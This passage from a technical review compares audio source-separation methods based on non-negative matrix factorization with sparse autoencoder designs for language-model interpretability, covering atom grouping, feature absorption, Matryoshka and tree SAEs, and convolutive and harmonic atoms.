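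The starting dictionary also mattered more for the faulty ad hoc method. When training began from random atoms instead of exemplars, its score on the development set fell from 8.07 to 6.15 decibels, while the correct method's score rose from 9.19 to 9.33. Much of the ad hoc method's apparent success at learning therefore came from its starting exemplars.

### Decoder length in sparse autoencoders

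Rescaling alone can also lower an SAE's L1 penalty, so designers often fix the decoder vectors at length one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) does this by normalizing every vector after each training step. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty to reduce, so it doesn't need normalization, but normalizing still lowered the reconstruction error slightly.

Resetting the length this way repeats only part of the audio mistake, because it leaves the activations unchanged instead of raising them again. But part of each update still changes the length, which the reset then undoes. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) avoids this by removing the part of the gradient that runs along the atom, so the rest can only turn the atom, as in the correct NMF method.

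Another solution is to let the decoder vectors have any length and multiply each activation by that length in the penalty. In the example with one atom, the penalty would apply to 8 × 1.25 = 10, so lengthening the atom would not reduce the penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) adopted this rule and described it as probably the most important change to the company's training method since *Towards Monosemanticity*. The earlier method had often produced many nearly identical features in large dictionaries. But Anthropic changed several things at once without testing each separately, so the improvement can't be credited to this rule alone. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) kept the rule when it replaced L1 with a different penalty.

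Correct scaling doesn't remove the shrinkage that L1 causes. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) considers a single feature of size 1 and a penalty weight of 1. The loss, (1 − h)² + h, is lowest when the activation h is one half, so the SAE rebuilds only half of the feature. Scale also affects comparisons between dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) advises researchers to record decoder lengths, because adding one unit of an atom can change a model by different amounts in different SAEs.

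### Sparse autoencoders with atoms built from data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes each SAE atom similar to an exemplar by restricting it to a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Averaging over hundreds of millions of points would be too slow, so k-means clustering first reduces the data to 32,000 cluster centres. Training adjusts only the weights, though a relaxed version also lets each atom move a small distance from its average.

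They tested the method on image models, whose hidden vectors describe patches of a picture. To measure stability, they trained each dictionary four times, matched atoms between runs as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. The table shows results for 2,000 atoms on the image model DINOv2. Convex NMF is an older method that also builds its atoms from data points.

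| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| SAE with an L1 penalty | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

The archetypal SAE seems to combine the stability of classical dictionary learning with the accuracy of a TopK SAE. That would be valuable because, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), classical dictionary learning is often reproducible but does not scale to the millions or billions of tokens used for SAEs.

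However, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that the stability comes from how the dictionaries are initialised. In the archetypal method, every atom starts as one of the cluster centres, and all runs use the same centres, so two runs begin with identical dictionaries. Ordinary SAEs begin with different random ones. To separate the effect of the shared start from that of the archetypal method itself, they also started ordinary TopK SAEs from the shared centres. The distances below are 1 minus the average similarity of paired atoms, so lower means more stable.

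| SAE and starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia 160M | Variance explained, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared centres | 0.243 | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared centres | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91.4% |

With the shared start, ordinary SAEs were more stable than archetypal ones and reconstructed the data better. In another experiment, archetypal SAEs on Pythia started from different random dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run had fallen from 0.88 to about 0.35, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it reached about 0.17. Restricting atoms to averages therefore slowed the runs' convergence on a common dictionary. These tests covered only one layer of one language model and images of rabbits, with no search for better settings, so the restriction might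 still help elsewhere.

Agreement between runs is more informative when they start from different dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs trained on a trained GPT-2 kept a large stable share of atoms, but this share collapsed when the GPT-2 had random weights. A shared starting dictionary could produce agreement in both cases. Brzozowski and Chung report a more promising method in *Aligned Training* (2026), which fixes the inner product of each atom's encoder and decoder vectors at one. This improved agreement between runs with different random starts on Gemma 2 2B, using about 65,000 atoms.

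Fel and colleagues' other two tests don't depend on agreement between runs. One measured how closely the atoms matched the directions that an image classifier uses for its classes. As the dictionary for ConvNeXt grew from 512 to 32,000 atoms, the average best similarity stayed at 0.17 for a TopK SAE but rose from 0.12 to 0.56 for the archetypal SAE with the loosest restriction. A large dictionary was more useful when its atoms came from the data, but the test may favour such atoms because averaging data from one class is a natural way to find that class's direction.

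The other test used artificial pictures, each a collage of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and a dictionary with one atom per object. Fel and colleagues measured how accurately the best atom for each object predicted whether that object was present. On DINOv2, the accuracy was 81% for TopK and 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE. If the objects are equally common, always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, so the TopK result is weaker than it looks. The archetypal result is encouraging, but Fel and colleagues knew the number of objects and set the dictionary size to match.

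Atoms built from data can still show absorption. If every hidden vector contains at least as much of the "starts with S" direction as of the "short" direction, so does every average of those vectors. No atom can then represent "short" alone unless the program first subtracts the mean of the data or relaxes the restriction enough.

### The label that sparse autoencoders lack

An audio engineer can use 1,000 atoms for speech without naming any of them, because they were all learned from a recording that contained only speech. Language models have no equivalent of that recording, since the hidden vector for a word such as "dog" may also represent its spelling, its grammatical role and the topic of the text. A dictionary trained only on text about dogs would learn atoms for all of these. Labelling the atoms "dog" would mean only that they were found in text about dogs, and the sum of their activations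 would not measure the concept of a dog.

Exemplars have the same limitation. A window of isolated speech contains one source, but a stored hidden vector contains everything the model represents at that token. Storing more vectors would make reconstruction easier but would not separate what each vector contains.

A label from outside the SAE can make splitting harmless for a particular purpose. In the first-letter task, the atom for "short" supplied about as much of the S direction as the main S atom usually did. Adding up all the atoms' contributions along that direction should recover the letter, even though the main S atom is inactive. But researchers know the direction only because they trained a probe on words with known first letters, and the probe already detects the letter without an SAE. This approach also can't group the atoms of a concept nobody has thought to look for.

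Labelling whole atoms would also be less exact than in audio, where a speech atom belongs to one dictionary and its entire contribution goes to the speech. The "short" atom contains both a letter and a word, and a feature for the word could belong with other adjectives or with words about size. Adding all of the atom's activation to a group for the letter S would count the rest of its content as part of the letter. Any method that learns the groups without labels therefore has to let an atom belong to several groups or divide the atom first.

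## Grouping split atoms into sources and hierarchies

When no separate recordings exist, an audio program can still use a large dictionary if it can group the atoms by source. It can't try every grouping, because there are almost 17 million ways to divide just 25 atoms between two sources. Programs instead group atoms whose spectra have a similar overall shape, as those from one instrument tend to, or atoms that fall silent together, as they do when a player stops. SAE designers have mostly instead trained the dictionary to keep general atoms alongside specific ones.

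### Grouping by the shape of the spectrum

Each note on an instrument has its own overtones, but the instrument's body strengthens and weakens the same frequency regions for every note. Spiertz and Gnann (2009), in *Source-Filter Based Clustering for Monaural Blind Source Separation*, used this pattern to group atoms after fitting them with NMF. They ran NMF with K = 25 on mixtures of two sources, then summed each atom's energy in 20 overlapping frequency bands and took logarithms. The logarithm turns the product of overtones and resonance in the spectrum into a sum, which makes the two easier to separate.

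Two ways of grouping the atoms into sources were compared. One summarised the broad shape of each atom in nine numbers and sorted the atoms with k-means clustering. The other ran NMF again, on the table of 20 bands by 25 atoms with K = 2, and assigned each atom to the source with the larger weight. The k-means method summarised each atom separately, while the second NMF searched for shapes that many atoms share.

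The test used 40 recordings of instruments, singing, speech and noise, mixed in all 780 possible pairs. The table gives the average SDR in decibels.

| Grouping method | Equally loud sources | Sources 20 dB apart |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.8 | −7.7 |
| k-means | 3.8 | −2.5 |
| Second NMF, Kullback-Leibler | 4.6 | −0.4 |
| Second NMF, Euclidean | 6.1 | −3.3 |
| Search using the true sources | 11.0 | 11.5 |

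For the last row, a program moved one atom at a time between the sources as long as the score improved. The same 25 atoms can therefore be grouped to give a separation of at least 11 dB, and even the best blind method lost about 5 dB by putting atoms in the wrong group.

The nearest equivalent for an SAE would be to group atoms with similar decoder directions. In the first-letter task, this would probably have missed the "short" atom, which was only weakly aligned with the S probe.

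### Grouping by silence

Lefèvre, Bach and Févotte (2011), in *Itakura-Saito nonnegative matrix factorization with group sparsity*, instead grouped atoms by timing while learning them. The user sets the number of groups and the number of atoms in each. The method assumes that the sources get louder and softer independently of one another.

The penalty follows from a model of loudness. In each frame (one column of the spectrogram), a source has a hidden loudness α, drawn from an inverse gamma distribution with parameters a and b. Its density is proportional to α^(−b−1) exp(−a/α). Given α, each of the source's m atoms has an activation drawn from an exponential distribution with mean α. If the activations add up to S, their joint density is α^(−m) exp(−S/α). Multiplying the two densities and integrating over every possible α gives

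∫ α^(−m−b−1) exp(−(a + S)/α) dα, which is proportional to (a + S)^(−(m+b)).

The negative logarithm of this is (m + b) log(a + S), plus a constant. Lefèvre and colleagues replace the factor m + b with an adjustable weight λ and add the result to the reconstruction error:

λ × (the sum of log(a + S) over all groups and frames).

The penalty depends only on the group's total activity, so it doesn't change with how the atoms in the group share that activity. The relevance weights used for pruning have a similar logarithm, but they sum one atom's use over the whole recording, whereas the group penalty sums the activity of several atoms in a single frame.

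A made-up example shows why the penalty favours the right groups. A bass plays alone in frame 1 and a guitar plays alone in frame 2. Each instrument has two atoms, each with an activation of 4 when the instrument plays, and a = 1. If each group holds one instrument, its total is 8 in one frame and 0 in the other, and the penalty before multiplying by λ is 2 log 9 = 4.39. If each group holds one atom from each instrument, its total is 4 in both frames, and the penalty is 4 log 5 = 6.44.

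The penalty can also silence a whole group. It adds λ/(a + S) to the denominator of the multiplicative update for an activation. Suppose λ = 1 and the numerator and denominator would both be 1 without the penalty, leaving the activation unchanged. In the next table, the guitar's atoms have picked up a little of the bass in frame 1.

| Frame | Guitar activations | Total | Added to denominator | Activations multiplied by |
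|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bass alone | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 2, guitar alone | 4 and 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

The weaker atom has an activation of 0.1 in both frames, but it shrinks faster in frame 1 because the rest of its group is also quiet. The added term grows as the group's total falls. If the bass atoms can replace what the guitar atoms no longer supply, ten rounds reduce the guitar's total from 0.4 to less than 0.001. In frame 2, no other group can replace the guitar, so the reconstruction becomes too quiet, which raises the numerator and stops the decline.

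To choose a and λ without the true sources, Lefèvre and colleagues divided each cell of the spectrogram by its reconstruction. If the model is right, these ratios follow an exponential distribution, so they picked the settings whose ratios came closest to that distribution. On artificial data with two groups that were never active together, this choice matched the best settings once there was enough data. But in the tests on music, they also tuned the number of atoms per group to maximise SDR, which requires the true sources.

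### The effect of overlap

Lefèvre and colleagues tested the method on bass and guitar tracks from the song "We are in love". In each mixture, one instrument played alone, then both played, then the other played alone, and the length of the middle part varied. For comparison, they ran plain NMF and grouped its atoms afterwards, either by choosing the groups with the lowest value of the same penalty or by using the true sources. Each cell gives the SDR for the bass, then the guitar.

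| Overlap | Grouped during the fit | Grouped after the fit | Grouped with the true sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.9, 13.6 | −67.5, 3.8 | 8.9, 13.9 |
| 33% | 4.3, 9.8 | −4.6, −7.4 | 4.6, 9.9 |
| 66% | 1.5, 7.7 | −5.3, −8.1 | 3.1, 8.7 |
| 100% | −5.1, −0.2 | −4.2, −2.7 | 2.5, 8.1 |

When the instruments overlapped by up to 66%, grouping atoms during the fit came within 2 dB of grouping them using the true sources. Grouping them afterwards failed even when the instruments never played together. Nothing in plain NMF forces the instruments into separate atoms, and an atom that mixes instruments contaminates whichever group it is put in. The right grouping of plain NMF atoms existed in every case, but the penalty was poor at identifying it unless it also influenced how the atoms were learned.

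The method failed when the instruments overlapped fully. The bass score was slightly worse than with grouping after the fit, and the guitar score was only about 2 dB better than random masking. Grouping the atoms using the true sources still gave positive scores for both instruments, so plain NMF had found usable atoms. But there was no moment when one instrument was silent, which would have shown which atoms belonged together.

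This evidence comes from one song, but it fits the penalty's design. Spiertz and Gnann's clue does not depend on silence, and their method achieved a positive average SDR on equally loud sources that played for the whole mixture. The two studies used different recordings, so their scores aren't comparable.

### Groups taken from other speakers

A program can also learn groups from recordings of people who aren't in the mixture. In *Universal Speech Models for Speaker Independent Single Channel Source Separation* (2013), Sun and Mysore trained a small dictionary for each of several speakers and joined the dictionaries into one large one. To separate a new voice from noise, the program has to find the speakers who sound most like that voice.

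They used the logarithmic penalty again, but added up each speaker's activations over the whole recording. After every standard NMF update, the program divides all of a speaker's activations by 1 + λ/(ε + the speaker's total), where ε is a small constant. This shrinks activations most for speakers who contribute little, and they eventually drop out. In a demonstration, the dictionary covered two women and a man, and the mixture contained one of the women and a motorcycle. As λ increased, the man's atoms became inactive first, then the other woman's, leaving only those of the woman in the mixture.

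The main test mixed speech from five new speakers with ten kinds of noise at equal loudness. The large dictionary had 10 atoms for each of 20 speakers.

| Speech dictionary | SDR with noise training | SDR without noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the mixture itself | 9.3 | not possible |
| Learned from the same speaker | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| Universal, from 20 other speakers | 10.4 | 6.2 |

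The universal dictionary did about as well as recordings of the actual speaker when the program also had examples of the noise. Without those examples, it was 1 dB worse. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Sun and Mysore used the true sources to choose the best λ.

Dictionary size had little effect on separation quality in Sun and Mysore's experiments. With 5 to 50 speakers and 5 to 50 atoms per speaker, the speech dictionary ranged from 25 to 2,500 atoms, but the average SDR stayed between 9.1 and 10.0 dB. It fell below that range only with 100 atoms per speaker, to between 8.4 and 9.0 dB. Extra speakers do little harm if the penalty can turn off each speaker's atoms as a group, but extra atoms within a speaker's group can still reconstruct the noise.

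Later audio work grouped atoms within a single source. Kim and Smaragdis (2015), in *Mixtures of Local Dictionaries for Unsupervised Speech Enhancement*, described speech with several small dictionaries, only one or a few of which are active at a time. An extra term keeps the atoms within each small dictionary similar. This limits the combinations that the program can build. Large learned dictionaries allowed too many combinations, which was their weakness compared with exemplars.

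Audio researchers have also built hierarchies. In *A Hierarchical Latent Mixture Model for Polyphonic Music Analysis* (2018), O'Brien and Plumbley built 30 small dictionaries from a dictionary of single piano pitches. Each small dictionary held three combinations of pitches, and the small dictionaries came to represent particular chords and intervals. The program defines each chord as a mixture of pitch atoms, so it can recognise a common chord and still identify its notes.

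On classical piano recordings, the method had an F-measure (a combined score for missed and false notes) of 75.5%, compared with 72.1% for a probabilistic version of NMF and 74.1% for a method that grouped atoms by pitch. The gain is modest, and it depends on O'Brien and Plumbley having learned the pitch atoms from recordings of isolated notes. SAEs have no such isolated examples of the simple concepts inside a compound.

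### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each inside the next. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 atoms. The encoder calculates the activations once, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden vector five times, using the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 atoms. The loss is the sum of the five squared errors, so the early atoms have to reconstruct the vector well without the later ones.

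The four-feature example from Chanin and colleagues shows how this discourages absorption. The parent feature occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with its child in 5%. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent atom, and the full dictionary adds a second atom. The table gives averages over all inputs.

| Dictionary | Squared error, inner | Squared error, full | L1, full |
|---|---|---|---|
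| Separate parent and child atoms | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Parent atom with a gap, plus a joint atom | 0.10 | 0 | 0.27 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the last two columns, so it is lower with the joint atom. The nested loss also includes the inner error, which doubles when the parent atom is inactive on inputs that contain the child. With an L1 weight of 0.1, absorption would add 0.05 to the nested loss and remove only 0.003.

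The inner dictionary also encourages the hedging described earlier. Tilting the parent atom about a quarter of the way toward the child reduces the inner error from 0.05 to 0.04. The nested loss therefore penalizes gaps in the parent atom, but rewards including a little of the child in it.

Bussmann and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with a tree of 20 features, in which a child never occurred without its parent. An ordinary SAE's parent atoms fell silent whenever a child was present, and the Matryoshka SAE's did not. (The training of the Matryoshka SAE used the true average number of active features, which would be unknown for a language model.)

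The next experiment used a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 atoms had an atom for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 atoms, the corresponding atom no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had atoms of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 atoms also had separate atoms for the two names, but its general atom for female words still responded to both.

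On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active atoms per token, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Atoms needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, given earlier, showed a similar reduction in absorption but a larger loss of explained variance (3 to 5 percentage points). The reduction in absorption is therefore well supported on the first-letter task, but the loss of explained variance varies.

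Absorption in Matryoshka SAEs also stayed low as the dictionary grew. Across dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 atoms, they improved or held steady on almost all measures, while other designs often got worse. A researcher can therefore add atoms for rare concepts with less risk to the general ones.

A test with known features was less favourable to Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model that had learned chess from written games, and checked whether the atoms matched properties of the board. Matryoshka SAEs matched these properties about as well as other designs when few atoms were active, and slightly worse when many were. The chess model is small, and board positions may not have the kind of hierarchy the method is meant to preserve. But the result shows that less absorption on spelling does not guarantee a better match to known features.

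The user has to choose a list of sizes instead of one. Using three nested dictionaries instead of five gave reconstructions that better preserved the language model's predictions, but absorption was higher. With ten, absorption was slightly lower, but the predictions and the scores for describing atoms in words were clearly worse. Giving the larger dictionaries more weight in the loss also improved predictions but increased absorption. All these changes move the SAE along the same trade-off between ordinary training and strict nesting.

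### Trees and shared cores

A Matryoshka SAE orders its atoms by level but does not record which specific atoms belong to which general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each atom a parent in an earlier level or leaves it at the top. A child atom can be active only when its parent is active. If the S atom is the parent of the "short" atom, the S atom must be active whenever the "short" atom is.

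Researchers often call one atom the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. Cao and colleagues show that this test isn't enough. One of their atoms responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so an atom for political words counted as its child. Another atom had no clear meaning but was active on a fifth of all tokens, so it counted as the parent of many unrelated atoms.

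They therefore add a condition on directions. A linear probe finds the direction of the child concept, and both the parent's and the child's decoder vectors must point partly along it. A nested training loss like that of a Matryoshka SAE encourages this, because the parent has to help reconstruct the input before the child is added. The program also moves inactive children to parents that are often active or leave large errors.

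On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,600 atoms, Tree SAEs had absorption and splitting scores close to those of Matryoshka SAEs and better than those of TopK SAEs. They also reconstructed the hidden vectors better than both. However, more of their atoms were never active, since a child atom gets no training while its parent is inactive. Cao and colleagues could nearly eliminate these atoms with an extra loss at every level, but in their main tests they applied this loss only at the first level because that gave better reconstruction.

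The same tests included the SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical*, whose active atoms are nearly perpendicular. It had the best reconstruction, but it showed more absorption and splitting than TopK. Making active atoms perpendicular is therefore not enough to preserve a hierarchy.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) look for general atoms that remain useful when the rest of the dictionary changes. They train a Matryoshka SAE and estimate how much each atom in its smallest dictionary affects the language model's predictions. The core is the smallest set of these atoms that accounts for 90% of the total effect. They copy the core's encoder vectors into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch.

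After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 atoms were in the core in both of the last two rounds. When Martin-Linares and Ling used the same number of random vectors as the core, training made the random vectors almost completely inactive, so the selected vectors were useful. But each round started with the previous core already in place, so the survival of the 197 atoms is weaker evidence of stability than agreement between independent runs would be.

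SAEs trained with the 197 vectors had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. But when few atoms were active, it became much harder to predict from a short description where an atom would respond. The main comparison did not count core atoms toward the limit on active atoms, but a version that did showed similar trends. Finding the core took seven training runs, each on up to 500 million tokens.

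### Merging atoms with semi-NMF

Another approach starts with specific atoms and merges them. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in the atoms, to the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The method sets all but the largest entries of each atom to zero, so each atom combines only a small group of neurons.

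They then ran semi-NMF again on the atoms, with a smaller K each time. For GPT-2 Small on sentences about time, the first round gave atoms for individual days. The next rounds merged these into atoms for the weekend and parts of the working week, and then into one atom for days of the week. This reverses feature splitting, and unlike a comparison between SAEs of different sizes, it shows how much each specific atom contributes to the general one.

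The atoms for the seven days shared a set of neurons, and each also had some of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised the model's scores for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that splitting may result from how the model builds specific features, not only from SAE training. For the days of the week, the evidence supports a mixture of the two earlier explanations. The model distinguishes the days, but each day's atom also contains a general part that the model uses for all of them. A dictionary with only the seven specific atoms would repeat that part in each one.

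With 100 atoms, semi-NMF was about as good as large public SAEs at detecting concepts in text and better at steering the model's output toward them. It also beat SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. These tests did not measure absorption, so they can't show whether semi-NMF has fewer gaps than a Matryoshka SAE. Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 atoms, and Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

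### Parents and children without silence

Lefèvre and colleagues' penalty requires each source to be silent at times while the other plays. A child concept never occurs without its parent, so only the parent ever appears alone. None of the bass and guitar mixtures had this one-sided pattern, because both instruments sometimes played alone at every overlap below 100%, and neither did at 100%.

To see what the penalty would do in the first-letter task, suppose an SAE has general atoms for S and T and specific atoms for "short" and "table". The input is the word "short", each feature has size 1, the features are perpendicular, and a = 1. The table gives the sum of log(1 + S) over two groups.

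| Atoms active on "short" | Grouped by letter | "Short" grouped with T, "table" with S |
|---|---|---|
| General S atom and specific atom | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Joint atom only | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If the general atom stays active, the penalty correctly groups "short" with S. After absorption, only one atom is active, so the penalty is the same for both groupings. It is also lower than before, so it rewards absorption, as L1 does. Adding the audio penalty to an SAE would therefore not be enough to close the gaps, at least in this example, and would help little in regrouping atoms that had already absorbed their parent.

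The audio method might suit families whose members occur together. In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues analyse inputs that contain several children of one parent at once, as a list of fruit might. Sun and Mysore's version could also help with topics because it adds up activity over a whole recording. A document about topology would activate many related atoms, even if no single token did. Both uses would still need testing on an SAE.

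Matryoshka SAEs avoid the problem because they rely on a difference in usefulness instead of independence. A parent occurs more often than any of its children, so it reduces the error more when atoms are scarce. But a rare parent may be left out of the inner dictionaries, and if it is at the same level as its children, the nested loss no longer protects it from them.

The hierarchy may also be less neatly nested in practice. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang and colleagues examined 7,067 atoms that had absorbed part of a first-letter atom, across 31 SAEs. None was active only where the letter atom was active, partly because an absorbing atom must, by definition, respond where the letter atom doesn't. But in almost all pairs of absorbing and letter atoms, the two were active together on some tokens and each was active without the other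 on others.

Each absorbing atom accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the letter atom missed. Recovering all the missed tokens for one letter could therefore require finding roughly a hundred atoms, many of which also represent other things. A tree that allows each atom only one parent cannot record these overlaps, nor can a method that assigns each atom to exactly one group.

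## Replacing fixed atoms with ones that can vary

Grouping identifies which atoms belong together without changing them. But splitting can also be a sign that the atoms are too rigid. A piano note changes between its attack and its decay, and a sung note slides in pitch, so no single fixed spectrum fits either. Audio researchers therefore designed atoms whose overtone strengths or pitch can change over time.

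A made-up example shows how much this can save. A singer's voice has a strong frequency peak and a weaker one two steps above it, and her pitch rises one step each moment. The steps are equal frequency ratios, like semitones, so changing pitch shifts the whole pattern without changing its shape.

| Step | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
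| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No column is a combination of the others, so fixed atoms need K = 4 to rebuild the slide exactly. A slide over 40 steps would need 40 fixed atoms. One shiftable atom, (2, 0, 1), is enough for a slide of any length, as long as the program also records the atom's position at each moment.

### Atoms that last several frames

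Smaragdis (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factor Deconvolution*, replaced each fixed spectrum with a short sequence of spectra. This method, now usually called convolutive NMF, approximates the spectrogram as

V ≈ Σₜ Wₜ H(→t), for t from 0 to T − 1.

Each column of Wₜ is one atom's spectrum t frames after the atom starts, and H(→t) is H with its columns moved t places to the right. One activation therefore produces the atom's whole sequence of spectra. The program updates H and every Wₜ with multiplicative rules like those of ordinary NMF. Smaragdis advises averaging the updates of H over all values of t in complex cases, because otherwise the last Wₜ can have too much influence.

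The made-up piano note with a hammer thump needed two fixed atoms for its three successive spectra. A convolutive atom with T = 3 stores all three and needs one activation, at the start of the note. The attack and the decay can no longer be split into separate atoms, although the convolutive atom contains more numbers than the two fixed atoms combined.

The atom's length is fixed, however. If the pianist holds the note slightly longer, the atom ends too early. Starting it again would fill the gap but add a second thump.

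Drum hits suit the method better because they vary less in length. Smaragdis tested it on a clip with four bass drum hits, two snare drum hits and a repeating hi-hat, using three atoms of ten frames each. Each atom matched one drum. The bass drum's atom began with a burst across a broad range of frequencies and then fell in frequency, as the real sound does. Smaragdis judged the separated drums only by ear, and he set K to the known number of drums.

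*Finding Latent Sources in Recorded Music with a Shift-Invariant HDP* (Hoffman, Blei and Cook, 2009) combined atoms of this kind with a prior that lets the data determine the number of atoms. It tested the method on 40 drum loops generated from two drum kits. Most drums had one matching atom, but in the loop shown in detail, one drum seems to be split over two. On 48 pop songs, the method found 575 atoms. Some sounded like a bass drum, a snare drum or a man singing "aah". Another sounded like a whistle and probably filled in details that the richer atoms missed. In preliminary experiments, such filler atoms were less common when atoms could vary from song to song. A sound can therefore still split if it varies in ways the atom doesn't allow.

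*Automatic music transcription*, an online tutorial on a method by Wu, Marmoret and Cohen (2022), compares fixed and convolutive atoms on piano music. In the first six seconds of a recording, the pianist plays six different notes one at a time, and ordinary NMF with seven atoms (K = 7) finds the six notes and the sound of the hammer. The next two seconds add two five-note chords, bringing the total to 14 different notes. With K = 15, NMF misses some of these notes and uses the spare atoms to refine notes already found.

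The convolutive version learns one 0.2-second template for each of the 14 notes from separate recordings, then solves only for the activations. It finds the correct five notes in both chords. But its templates also specify in advance which notes occur and how each one sounds, so the improvement can't be credited to the longer atoms alone. All the templates are slightly active at every attack, possibly because they all contain the same hammer noise. When trained on every piano note, the method performs nearly as well as fully supervised neural networks, but it does worse on a different piano or under different recording conditions.

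### Atoms with a known pitch

The overtones of a pitched note are close to whole-number multiples of its lowest frequency. A harmonic constraint builds this knowledge into the atoms. In *Adaptive harmonic spectral decomposition for multiple pitch estimation*, Vincent, Bertin and Badeau write each atom as

wₖ = Σₘ eₖₘ pₖₘ.

Each pₖₘ is a fixed spectrum that covers a few neighbouring overtones of one pitch, and the program learns only the non-negative weights eₖₘ. The weights adapt the atom to the instrument, but they can't move it to another pitch or add peaks between the overtones. The user no longer has to guess the number of notes, because the dictionary can have an atom for every pitch in the range.

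The constraint can separate notes that always sound together, such as the low and high notes in the earlier chord, (2, 3, 1, 1) at 200, 300, 400 and 600 Hz. An atom at 200 Hz may contain energy only at 200, 400 and 600 Hz, and an atom at 300 Hz only at 300 and 600 Hz, so neither can rebuild the chord alone. Only the energy at 600 Hz remains ambiguous, because both notes could have an overtone there. Fixing the proportions of neighbouring overtones, as the pₖₘ do, can determine how much of that energy belongs to each note.

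On piano recordings, the method improved pitch estimation by 6% to 10% over other unsupervised versions of NMF. It did about as well as NMF with atoms trained on piano notes in advance.

Raczyński, Ono and Sagayama (2009), in *Extending Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, applied a looser constraint. They set every entry of an atom to zero except those at its overtones. Multiplicative updates can't change a zero, so the atom keeps its pitch while the strength of each overtone adapts. They expected this to work best, but on a Chopin nocturne it did worse than both atoms with fixed, artificial overtones and atoms trained on piano recordings. They blame overfitting. Adding penalties for sparsity, overlap between notes and abrupt changes improved the adaptive atoms, but the fixed artificial ones were still slightly better, so giving atoms more freedom does not always improve results.

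Most drum sounds, like a piano's hammer blow, lack the regular overtones that these atoms assume. The tests described here used piano music, so they don't measure how drums affect transcription, but a small calculation shows what to expect. Suppose a drum hit has the flat spectrum (1, 1, 1, 1) at the same four frequencies. If the overtones can adapt, the two harmonic atoms together can rebuild the hit exactly, and the transcription will contain two notes that nobody played. If the atoms are fixed at (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 1), the best fit under the Euclidean measure still activates both notes, but leaves 15% of the energy unexplained. An engineer could add unconstrained atoms for unpitched sounds, but would then have to choose how many.

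### Atoms that shift in pitch

In *Nonnegative Matrix Factor 2-D Deconvolution for Blind Single Channel Source Separation*, Schmidt and Mørup let each atom shift in both time and frequency. On a frequency axis with equal ratios, their model is

V ≈ Σ_τ Σ_φ (W_τ moved up φ steps) × (H_φ moved right τ frames).

H_φ holds each atom's activations at a pitch φ steps above its starting position. One atom can then represent every note of an instrument. This removes the kind of splitting seen in the Louis Armstrong recording.

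In this model, an instrument's spectrum has the same shape at every pitch, but the resonances of a real instrument's body stay at fixed frequencies. Shifting the atom moves these resonances along with the overtones, so the fit gets worse as the shift grows.

Shifting also makes it easier to merge sources. An atom with a single peak, shifted to every position, could rebuild any spectrogram V if the activations were a copy of V. K would be 1, but the atom would contain no information about the instruments. A fixed dictionary with one atom per frequency fails in the same way. A sparsity penalty on the activations discourages this kind of solution.

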